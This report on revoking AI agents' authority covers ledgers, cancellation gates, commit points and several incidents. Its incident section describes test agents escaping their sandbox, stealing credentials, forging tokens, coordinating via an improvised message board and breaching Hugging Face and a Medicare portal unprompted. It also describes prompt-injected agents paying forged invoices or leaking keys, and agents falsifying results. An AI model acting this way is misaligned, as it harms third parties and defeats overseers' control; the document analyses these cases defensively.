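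Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, treat every copy, new version and restored backup as a new agent. A ledger that the agents can't change gives each one a new number and records its parent and all its earlier ancestors. It then applies these rules:

- If A has $100 left to spend and the operator splits it into two copies, they have to divide the $100. Otherwise, each could spend the full amount.
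- When a new version replaces A, the ledger disables the old version and enables the new one in a single step, so a crash can't leave both active.
- If the operator revokes A, every agent with A among its ancestors loses authority. A copy that has been switched off for a month fails at its first protected call, even if nobody knew it existed.
- A restored backup gets a new number and needs a new authorization, even if its code is identical to the old version's. It doesn't recover money already spent or grants already revoked.

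The ledger gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases, allowing 14 and refusing 18. Revoking authority only along chains of grants gave the expected answer in 23, missing problems such as an old and a new version running at the same time. Zhu and Wang also stopped the program at 16 points during a replacement, and it always recovered with exactly one version active. However, they wrote the test cases and built simplified versions of the alternatives, so these results mainly confirm that the ledger follows its rules.

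The ledger allows each agent only one parent, so it can't represent C. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends it commands. A company that both shares and copies agents would need to combine this ledger with something like VERA, and neither paper tests that combination.

### When another organisation does not cooperate

Suppose C sends documents to agent D, which belongs to a translation company with its own issuer. If C loses both its grants, D should stop working on those documents too. But the operator has to ask the company to revoke D's token, and the company may respond slowly or not at all.

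The theft of tokens from Drift, a sales chat agent, shows how this can delay a response. *When Your Agent Crosses Multiple Independent Systems, Who Vouches for It?* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that in August 2025 attackers used the tokens to reach data at more than 700 organisations, each of which accepted them independently. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but nobody notified Cloudflare until 23 August. The exposed data included 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which Drift couldn't cancel by revoking its own credentials.

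Kolhe blames the lack of a standard way to pass revocations between organisations. CAEP events could do some of this, but only if both sides have set them up beforehand. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells products for this problem.

If the translation company doesn't report back, the operator can't conclude that D has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* allows three verdicts, in effect stopped, still active and indeterminate. If the company offers no reliable way to check, block or time-limit D's authority, and no proof that D's work has ended, the operator can't reach the verdict "stopped", however long it waits. VERA can't establish whether D has stopped either if the company signs a false list of the grants D has accepted.

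The operator can still make its own gateways refuse D's calls without the company's help. But it can't take back documents that D already has, or cancel jobs that D has queued on its own company's systems, so it has to limit the risk before C hands over any work. C should send only the document that needs translating. If D has to fetch anything itself, it should use a token that comes from the operator's own issuer and expires within minutes.

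## Stopping work already under way

An operator revoking an agent's credentials also has to deal with actions that have started but not finished. A payment, for example, may wait in a queue and then at a payment service before the money moves, and the operator is less able to stop it at each later stage.

### Following one payment

Suppose an invoice agent reads a forged invoice containing a hidden instruction and decides to pay $4,800 into an attacker's account. The operator notices and revokes the agent's credential. Whether revocation prevents the loss depends on how far the payment has progressed.

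| Stage | What has happened | What the revocation prevents | What else the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent has chosen to pay but hasn't called the payment tool | This payment, if the revocation has reached the gateway | Nothing more for this payment |
| Queue | The company's payment program has accepted the job and will run it at 5 p.m. | New jobs | Delete the job |
| Reservation | The payment service has set the money aside | New reservations | Cancel the reservation at the payment service |
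| Commit point | The payment service has sent the money | Later payments | Ask for the money back |

An action reaches its commit point when the tool performing it can no longer withdraw it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the examples of handing over an email for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment.

Revoking an agent's credential does not stop a payment the agent has already queued, because the program that runs the queue uses its own credential. A reserved payment can also go through after revocation if the payment service checks the agent's token when it sets the money aside but not when it sends it. An operator who controls these systems should have them check the agent's authority again immediately before sending the money.

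If the connection fails before the payment service replies, the operator can't tell whether the service sent the money or even received the request. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking the agent's authority blocks another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. The operator has to ask the service about the original request and count the $4,800 as possibly spent until the service answers.

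Agents also make lost replies more dangerous. When the reply to a payment request is lost, ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, so the service can recognise the duplicate and ignore it. An agent may instead split the payment in two or switch to another tool. The new request then has a different identifier, and the attacker may receive the money twice.

### Why three signs of a stop are not enough

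An agent's work can continue after its task is cancelled, its process has ended and its token no longer works. In an example from *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, an agent puts a job in a queue and makes a reservation with a service before it is shut down. A worker on another machine can still pick up the job and complete the reservation.

Cancelling a task is usually only a request. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, both rely on the receiving system to stop the work. A successful reply means the system has accepted the request or tried to act on it, but work it has already passed on may continue.

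When a process ends, one program has stopped, but scheduled jobs and reservations on other machines can continue without it. Revoking a token or letting it expire doesn't cancel jobs that a service has already accepted.

### Cancellations and timeouts in six frameworks

Even within a single program, an action can go ahead after the software reports that it has stopped. Khan tested this in six frameworks for building agents, using small programs without a language model to separate the frameworks' behavior from a model's decisions. Each program started a tool, then cancelled the run or let a deadline pass. The tool wrote to a log at its commit point, which showed whether the action took effect after the stop.

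| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a separate thread | Cancelled, asynchronous tool | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Landed | Stopped | Landed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Landed | No result | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Landed | Stopped | Landed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Landed | Stopped | Stopped, or refused the setting |
| CrewAI | Landed | No result | Landed before the late timeout report |
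| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Doesn't apply | Landed | Landed |

Much of the difference comes from how the tool runs. Asynchronous code pauses at certain points, for example while it waits for a server, and Python can cancel it there. A thread runs alongside the rest of the program, and Python has no safe way to force it to stop. In all five Python frameworks, a tool on a separate thread completed its action after the program received confirmation that it was cancelled. A developer who moves a payment tool onto a thread can therefore break cancellation without noticing. In JavaScript, even asynchronous work kept going, because the language can't interrupt it once it has started.

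OpenAI's framework stopped asynchronous tools at the deadline and rejected timeouts on synchronous tools, which it couldn't interrupt. This helps developers discover the problem during setup instead of after an unwanted payment. CrewAI didn't report the timeout until the tool had finished, so the program waited past its deadline and the action happened anyway. The tested versions of LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no timeout setting for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program.

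Every result was the same in at least three separate environments. The tests show that these failures happen, but not how often they happen in companies. Khan also found two independent public reports of similar faults. In one, part of a LangGraph agent didn't stop when its run was cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler kept running to the end after a cancellation or timeout, so the clean timeout result in the table may not hold for every LlamaIndex program.

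Temporal, a system that records each step of a long job so that the job can resume after a crash, does not solve the problem automatically. It delivers a cancellation only when a running step checks in, and developers have to write the check-ins. In Khan's test, a step that checked in regularly stopped without acting, while the same step without check-ins completed its action after the cancellation. A step that overran its deadline also completed its action. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour.

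Approval steps had a related weakness. In all five frameworks that can ask a person to approve an action before it runs, a parallel action could go ahead while the person was still deciding.

### A gate in front of every action

Khan also built SoundGate, a separate program that controls when tools may act. Before the payment tool contacts the payment service, it sends the gate the agent's run number and a fixed name for the action, such as "pay invoice 771". The gate then releases or refuses the action. Once the operator cancels the run at the gate, the gate refuses every later request from that run.

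A thread that is still running after the cancellation can finish its calculations, but the gate blocks it from making the payment. The gate also rejects a second request with the same run number and action name, so a simple retry can't pay the invoice twice. This protection fails if the agent gives the retry a new name, so the tool's code should set the name instead of the model.

With the gate in place, none of the late actions from the earlier tests went through in any of the six frameworks, and five repetitions gave the same results. CrewAI still kept the program waiting past its deadline.

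Khan ran an agent on 20 customer service tasks from a public benchmark, with the gate checking every call that changed data. The gate released all 20 such calls, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each and at most 3.3. A typical task took about 37 seconds with or without the gate. Twenty tasks are too few to show that the gate never affects an agent's success, but the extra time is negligible for payments and emails.

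The gate works only if every tool checks with it before acting, because it can't block a tool that a developer forgot to connect. Khan's Python wrapper, which connects a tool to the gate, is only 22 lines long, but finding every tool in a large company's software takes much more work.

The operator can reduce this risk by limiting the tools' network access to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to contact an outside service. Khan tested this with the five Python frameworks, and the operating system refused the direct connections. Tools that act by writing to shared files need a separate restriction.

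Even with every tool connected, the gate can't recall an action it has already released. If the operator cancels the run a millisecond after the gate releases a payment, the payment may still go through. The gate can also stop legitimate work, because tools must not act when they can't reach it. When Khan killed and restarted the gate during a test, it still blocked actions from a cancelled run.

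### Confirming that a grant can cause nothing more

A gate inside one company doesn't cover a payment that has already moved to another company's queue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a protocol for checking whether a withdrawn grant can still cause an action at any of the services involved:

1. **Retire the authority.** The issuer gives each grant a version number. To stop the invoice agent, it records that version 1 has ended. In the same step, it fixes the list of services, message routes and messages in transit that the check must cover.
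2. **Block new grants.** The issuer refuses to create, extend or pass on authority under version 1. Jobs that already have that authority can still act until they meet a barrier.
3. **Place a barrier at each service.** Each service marks a point in its own log and refuses any version 1 action that arrives later. It issues a receipt for each version 1 action that was still outstanding or that it accepted before the barrier.
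4. **Account for messages in transit.** Two services can both report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. Each message therefore has a unique number, and the operator must match it with evidence that a listed service accepted it, a barrier refused it or it expired.
5. **Report the result.** The protocol has the three verdicts already applied to the translation company: "finished" (complete evidence shows no open jobs), "not finished" (a job is known to be open) and "unknown" (evidence is missing or contradictory).

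Suppose the issuer retires version 1 at 10:00:00 and the payment service places its barrier at 10:00:04. A payment that the service accepted at 10:00:02 goes through and needs a receipt. The service refuses a payment that arrives at 10:00:06. The protocol relies on the order of events in each service's own log, so the clocks at different services don't have to agree.

A result of "finished" means that version 1 can't cause any more payments. It doesn't mean that anyone has reversed the payment from 10:00:02 or that every program has stopped. A shared agent may still be working for another user under a separate grant.

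### Testing the barrier

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* includes 17 tests. In the most informative ones, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the controller intervened. The worker acknowledged the cancellation, then tried to carry out the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
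| Cancelled the task and retired the grant | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the grant and placed a barrier at the service | 2 | Rejected both times |

The action and its timing were the same in each case, so the barrier explains the different result. Retiring the grant alone wasn't enough because the worker already had permission to act. The barrier also worked after a system restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the revocation.

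All 17 tests gave the expected result, including "unknown" in two tests where evidence was missing. A separately written checking program confirmed every result and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. However, the researchers chose the tests and the expected results, and everything ran on a local system with harmless stand-ins for real actions. The tests are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show that banks, email providers or other agent platforms could support it.

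The protocol's main condition is that the operator has registered every route by which the agent's authority could cause an action. If the operator hasn't registered a scheduled job that pays invoices every Friday, the check can return "finished" even though the job can still pay the attacker.

Few outside services are likely to offer such barriers soon. A company can get part of the benefit by sending all payments through its own gate, which checks the grant just before each commit point. This check acts as the barrier, but the company still has to ask the payment service about requests it has already sent.

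### What nobody can recall

After the commit point, the operator can only try to repair the damage, and the chance of success depends on what the agent did.

| Completed action | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sent confidential files to an outsider | Ask for their deletion and replace any passwords in them | Copies, and whatever the recipient has learned |
| Sent a false message to a customer | Send a correction | Decisions the customer made before reading it |
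| Settled a payment | Ask the recipient or the bank to return it | The whole loss, if the recipient has moved the money |
| Deleted a file | Restore a backup | The loss of changes made since the backup |

Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access to a data source prevents future reads but doesn't remove information the agent has already stored. If the office assistant saved a summary of the stolen contracts in its memory, the operator has to delete or restrict that summary separately to prevent another leak.

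### Reversing a completed action

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one. If a purchasing agent has ordered laptops, paid the supplier and booked a courier, the company can cancel the courier, then ask the supplier to cancel the order and refund the payment. In software engineering, a saga is a series of steps with planned compensating actions.

Revocation doesn't automatically start compensation, which *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* treats as separate work that needs its own authorization. The company shouldn't give that authorization to the agent whose credentials it has just revoked, because the agent may still be following the attacker's instructions. A person or another program should work from a list of confirmed actions, with permission to reverse only those.

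Compensation is often slower and more expensive than the original action. The courier may charge a cancellation fee, the supplier may refuse the return, and staff may spend days recovering a payment that took a second to send. Somebody also has to design and test a way to reverse each action an agent can take, and some actions can't be reversed.

Reversing an action before confirming that it happened can cause new harm. Suppose an agent mistakenly tries to refund a customer $200, and the payment service's reply is lost. If the refund never went through and the company charges the customer $200 to reverse it, the customer loses $200. The company should first check with the service whether the refund went through.

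### Delaying the commit point

Holding an action for a while before its commit point gives the operator time to cancel it. If a hijacked agent makes payments at a steady rate, the number that the operator can't stop is roughly:

payments sent = payment rate × (time until the operator cancels held payments − length of delay)

A delay on payments prevents all the harmful ones if it is longer than the operator needs to notice the problem and cancel them. For example, if the agent makes one harmful payment a minute and the operator takes 20 minutes to notice and cancel the waiting payments, a delay of more than 20 minutes stops them all.

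| Length of delay | Harmful payments sent | Wait for each legitimate payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | None |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0 | 30 minutes |

Delaying an agent's payments works only if the program that releases them checks the agent's authority again at the end of the delay. Otherwise, the payments will go out on schedule even if the operator has revoked the agent's credential. Somebody also has to look for problems during the delay.

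Delays also tie up money. If a company makes 40 legitimate payments an hour, averaging $500, a 30-minute delay keeps about 20 payments, worth $10,000, waiting at any time. The company may also miss a discount or lose a booking to another customer.

It therefore makes sense to match the delay to the risk. The invoice agent could pay familiar suppliers immediately but hold the first payment to a new bank account overnight. The payment to the attacker would then still be waiting the next morning. A delay would also suit an email with confidential attachments to a new address, but not a hospital alarm.

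### Actions that may still bind the company

A company that revokes an agent's credential may still be bound by what the agent does afterwards. In law, an agent has actual authority when its principal has given it permission to act, and withdrawing that permission ends the authority. But common-law countries also recognise apparent authority, which can bind a principal whose own conduct has led someone to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. That belief can still be reasonable after the principal withdraws permission if nobody has told the other party.

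Suppose a purchasing agent has ordered parts from the same supplier every week for six months, and the company has paid each time. The company revokes the agent's authority on Monday, but an order already in a queue reaches the supplier on Tuesday. The supplier, unaware of the change, ships the parts and could plausibly argue that the company must pay. The attacker who sent the forged invoice couldn't argue this, having known that the company hadn't agreed to the payment.

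Courts may not apply the rule to AI agents in this way, because it developed for people and companies acting on behalf of others, and an AI agent isn't a legal person. A court might instead treat the order as the company's own act, carried out through software. The company could have to pay either way.

*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that an agent's acts may still bind a government department after the department withdraws the agent's authority, and that the department would have to show when it tried to stop them. The paper also cites two 2024 decisions on responsibility for automated systems. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US federal court declined to dismiss a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

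The Air Canada decision suggests that a company can't easily blame its software. The Workday claim concerned whether the vendor, rather than its software, was a legal agent. Neither case dealt with an AI agent whose authority the company had already withdrawn, so they leave open how apparent authority would apply after a revocation.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that other organisations' systems should check an agent's credential and refuse to deal with the agent once the credential has been revoked. It also proposes recording the time between the legal end of the agent's authority and the moment the agent stopped. If a supplier could easily have checked the credential but didn't, the supplier might have more trouble arguing that it reasonably believed the agent still had authority.

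Until such checks are common, the operator should directly notify everyone who regularly deals with the agent. It can use the agent's logs to find them, and should start with anyone who has an open order or a payment due. The notice should include when the agent's authority ended and whom to ask about unfinished business. The operator should keep proof of when it sent the notice.

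## What happened in real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. They escaped their isolated test environment, collected other people's credentials and used them to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the solutions to the test. Both companies have published timelines detailed enough to follow the response almost hour by hour. Times below are in UTC unless stated otherwise.

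### The weekend of 11 July

According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents first succeeded against Hugging Face's own systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when a production machine returned secrets from its configuration. They ran their first command on a production machine at 16:07, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

The agents had started with credentials that were already public. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face and shared them with the others. Each token let its holder change things in the owner's account. Anyone could have found and reported these tokens earlier, though the agents might then have found another way in.

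Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, which connected several signals of an intrusion. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests it did so on Monday, about two days after the agents got in. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so slow weekend cover may have been part of the problem.

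The agents took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud services, code repositories, databases and staff messaging system, along with dozens of API keys for other companies' services. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens.

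They had also forged a token with Hugging Face's signing material and used the token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The issuer has no record of a forged token, so an operator can't look it up and revoke it. The remedy is to replace the signing key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it.

### A disclosure without a culprit

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had reported the matter to law enforcement but didn't know which model had driven the agents. The most visible evidence pointed to other victims. The 14 tokens belonged to Hugging Face users, and the agents worked from a program that an unrelated customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Of the five attribution questions, Hugging Face could answer which credentials the caller had used, but that didn't lead to the agents' operator.

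In Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, blamed a customer for leaving open an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code. He said that Modal's own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI's report gives the same account.

The agents also used an account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to store stolen credentials and data. On 9 July, they found the account's login in a public archive of leaked text, and they were using it 45 minutes later. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that service beyond the misuse of the account.

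Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its explanation of how. While stopping the intrusion, responders recovered some of the agents' logs from the program on Modal. They later matched these with Hugging Face's own records, which made the reconstruction more trustworthy than one based on the agents' logs alone.

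Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. By its estimate, the analysis took hours instead of days, and the credentials in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

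### How OpenAI learned of its own role

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems, but nothing yet connected that activity with Hugging Face.

The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face for help revoking them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. During its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

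OpenAI identified itself as the source a week after the last reconstructed action, largely because it was trying to revoke somebody else's credentials. The server name alone would have been weaker evidence, since an outside attacker might have broken into OpenAI and worked from there. An innocent explanation was much harder to find once both companies had the same stolen credentials and storage account in their evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

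Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's written report gives the date as 17 July and describes it as the day after the disclosure, so 17 July is probably right. Willison also says that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, but the report confirms this for only two of them.

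### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 26 June, the agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, the server from which the test machines downloaded software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

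The agents kept the server so busy that it failed late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new test runs a shared login. They couldn't have told from that login which agent was using it.

The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at six minutes past midnight that night, the agents reached the internet again by a different route. Revocation had worked on the credentials it covered, but OpenAI had restarted agents on the same kind of task in an environment from which they could still reach the internet.

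OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, and an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. The events of 19 July show how much can happen in between:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's secrets |
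| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on Artifactory |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

Responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation, and the administrator account remained for another seven hours. Even credentials that expired after five minutes would barely have shortened the total time unless someone had also stopped their renewal.

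On 13 July, agents stole Artifactory's signing key and left a copy in the server's storage. Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the copy and used it to create a new administrator token. With the key, they could create another whenever they needed one, so revoking tokens one at a time would not have stopped them.

By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family had been shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found one more version of the model still in use and shut it down too.

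### Reconciling the dates and the count

Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. These dates are compatible because Hugging Face also counted the agents' actions on the Modal-hosted program before they got into its own systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions for 9 July, 1,135 for 10 July, 7,677 for 11 July, 3,892 for 12 July and 1,130 for 13 July. More than a quarter of the actions therefore came before the agents first breached Hugging Face's production systems.

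These figures also give a real attack speed to compare with the five calls a second assumed in the exposure arithmetic. The agents averaged fewer than three reconstructed actions a minute over the whole period and just over five a minute on the busiest day, which is about a sixtieth of the assumed rate. The true rate was probably higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, and one action could start a program that did much more.

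The agents had access for almost 58 hours, from the first leaked secret on Saturday morning to the last reconstructed action on Monday afternoon. That gave Hugging Face time for a person to intervene, but only if someone had noticed. Waiting one more hour for a token to expire would have added less than 2% to the time the agents had access.

Later reports also corrected the account of who had acted. According to breached.company, a website that covers data breaches, early coverage described a single agent working over one weekend, and both details were wrong. OpenAI found that agents in separate test runs had shared credentials and methods through a message board they had improvised on Artifactory. The first messages dated from May. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards reduced.

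The correction matters for revocation as well as for blame, because an operator who believed the first version of events might have stopped one agent and left the others running with the same stolen credentials.

Issuing new credentials couldn't undo the agents' earlier download of four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The agents had also accessed five customer datasets, which appeared to be connected with the test. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or datasets.

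### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and evaluation runs and found another break-in, in which an internal agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows the response through emails and text messages the government released in November.

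The agent hadn't used an account or password, so Services Australia had no credential to revoke and had to fix the flaw in the portal instead. Services Australia didn't know anything had happened until OpenAI told it.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful access | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim notices for itself | About 13 July | Never |
| OpenAI knows its agent was responsible | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after up to 54 days |
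| OpenAI notifies the victim | 20 July, after 9 days | 9 September, after 83 days |

Newspapers and the Australian prime minister gave the last delay as 84 days instead of 83. The extra day comes from counting from the UTC date of the access to the Australian date of the email. The access took place between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in Australia, which was 9 September in UTC.

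OpenAI had recorded the incident internally four weeks before it sent the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. During those four weeks, Services Australia couldn't fix the flaw because it didn't know about it, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

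The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours after it arrived, began to confirm the flaw three days later and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. A phone call to a named security officer would probably have saved several days, so operators should find such contacts before they need them.

OpenAI told the agency that the model had read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information.

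### A stolen key that worked for three weeks

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a first-hand account of a simpler theft. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server. A fault silently disabled the control page's login, leaving the page open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and prompted an agent to reveal the API key it used to access its model.

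The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR lost no money, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. This arrangement was one reason nobody noticed the misuse, since METR had no bill to check and could not set a spending limit on the key. Its staff also expected heavy use and strange error messages, since large tests of new models routinely produce both.

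Once METR realised that the extra usage didn't come from a test, it quickly revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its contents for investigation, replaced every credential on it, and then copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. Revoking only the stolen API key wouldn't have been enough, because the attacker had installed their own login key on the server and could have returned to prompt an agent for the replacement key.

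The losses averaged almost $29,000 a day. At that rate, a $50,000 spending limit would have stopped the attacker in less than two days, even if METR had noticed nothing. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and shortened the lifetimes of its credentials. It hasn't said who the attacker was.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. It switched off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data while it investigated. It found no sign that the attackers had obtained private data. A research organisation can tolerate such a shutdown more easily than a company whose customers depend on its services.

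### One integration, hundreds of organisations

In August 2025, thieves took tokens from the sales chat agent Drift and used them to reach hundreds of organisations. They did not have to break into each one separately, because one supplier held tokens for every customer that had connected the agent to its data. Each customer's systems would have recorded the thieves' calls as coming from an integration the customer had approved.

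Storing the tokens centrally also made part of the response easier, because Drift could cancel its own credentials for everyone. But the Cloudflare tokens in the stolen data still worked, and Cloudflare had no reason to revoke them during the three days before anyone told it of the theft. The three-day figure comes from Kolhe's second-hand account, so it may be less reliable than dates companies give for their own incidents.

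A customer can limit which records an integration reads and keep passwords and keys out of those records, but it can't control how quickly its supplier reports an incident.

### Five minutes from search to theft

In November 2026, Microsoft reported attacks that used ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in after a person sets the goal. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes agents that searched GitHub for the secrets that applications use to prove their identity to an OAuth issuer. In one case, an agent found such a secret and signed in as the application. It began taking data from the victim's store of passwords and keys five minutes after the search started, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026).

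Even an immediate alert at sign-in would have left less than five minutes to understand it and revoke the secret, so a person who needs 15 minutes to examine an alert would have been at least ten minutes too late. Refusing individual calls might not have stopped the agent either. When its first requests for data failed because of a technical error, it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

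However, the five minutes began when the agent started searching, and the secret may have been public for months or years by then. GitGuardian found that most secrets leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026, which suggests that owners often have plenty of time to revoke a secret but don't do so. A person can't revoke a secret fast enough once an agent like this has signed in, but could have prevented the theft by noticing the leak and revoking the secret earlier. It is safer to have a scanner revoke the secret automatically as soon as it appears in public.

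GitGuardian also tested how easily ARTEX finds secrets by hiding nine credentials in a simulated code repository. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight. It started looking within 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. The developer had deleted one of the eight, a key, in the change right after adding it, but the agent found it in the repository's history. Deleting a leaked key from a file therefore doesn't replace revoking it. The model declined to use the credentials, so this test covers only the search.

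Other ARTEX attacks left more time to respond. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a password-guessing campaign by Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to China. The campaign produced more than 151,000 failed logins, at up to 2,900 a minute, and took just under three hours to reach privileged access. A monitoring team should notice that many failures well before then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also considers such tools easier to detect because they sacrifice stealth for speed, but warns that later versions may be stealthier.

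Recognising ARTEX isn't enough to identify the attacker. Microsoft has named six groups that use it, some linked to China and others to North Korea. Users can also change the network addresses it works from.

### Where the time went

In most of these cases, revoking the credential took less time than detecting the problem, passing on the warning or deciding to act. METR took three weeks to notice the theft, then revoked access immediately. OpenAI's June alert arrived within a day, but staff decided to let the evaluation continue. In the Medicare case, detection took up to 54 days and notification another four weeks. The Cloudflare tokens stayed valid because the warning arrived late. The exception is the ARTEX theft, which took five minutes, so no human response after sign-in would have been fast enough.

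Most of the attackers also started with a credential that someone had left exposed. Hugging Face users' tokens were in a public dataset, the Organization 1 login was in an archive of leaked text, the ARTEX secret was on GitHub, and METR's key was on a server that had lost its login page. Revoking or hiding those credentials earlier would have required no new protocol, but the Medicare portal needed a software fix instead.

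Each theft also gave access to more credentials. Drift's data contained other companies' tokens, METR's attacker left a login key behind, and OpenAI's agents took two organisations' signing material. Revoking only the credential in the first alert would therefore have left a way to regain access.

### Why disclosed incidents are a biased sample

The public knows about these incidents because somebody noticed them, investigated, and chose or was required to publish the findings. OpenAI linked its agents to the July intrusion after Hugging Face had detected and announced it. That discovery prompted OpenAI to review billions of past runs, where it found the Medicare incident. A company that keeps poor logs or doesn't review them will find fewer incidents to report.

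Noisy attacks are more likely to be in the sample. The agents in OpenAI's tests overloaded a server, and Storm-0940 caused thousands of failed logins a minute. An agent that quietly read a few files with a valid token might never appear. Detection times in these cases are probably shorter than the average for all misuse, because the sample leaves out misuse that nobody has detected yet. But the cases may exaggerate the typical harm, since few companies publish a report about an agent they stopped after one bad call.

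Publication rules also bias the record of incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September but left out the Medicare case, which it already knew about. OpenAI's rules put incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", and the six reports came from faster tracks. Anyone who counted only those reports would have concluded that the models had harmed nobody outside the company.

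METR has collected 44 cases in which large developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or falsified results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases show that the July intrusion wasn't unique, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows the total number of agent runs or how many similar failures remain undiscovered.

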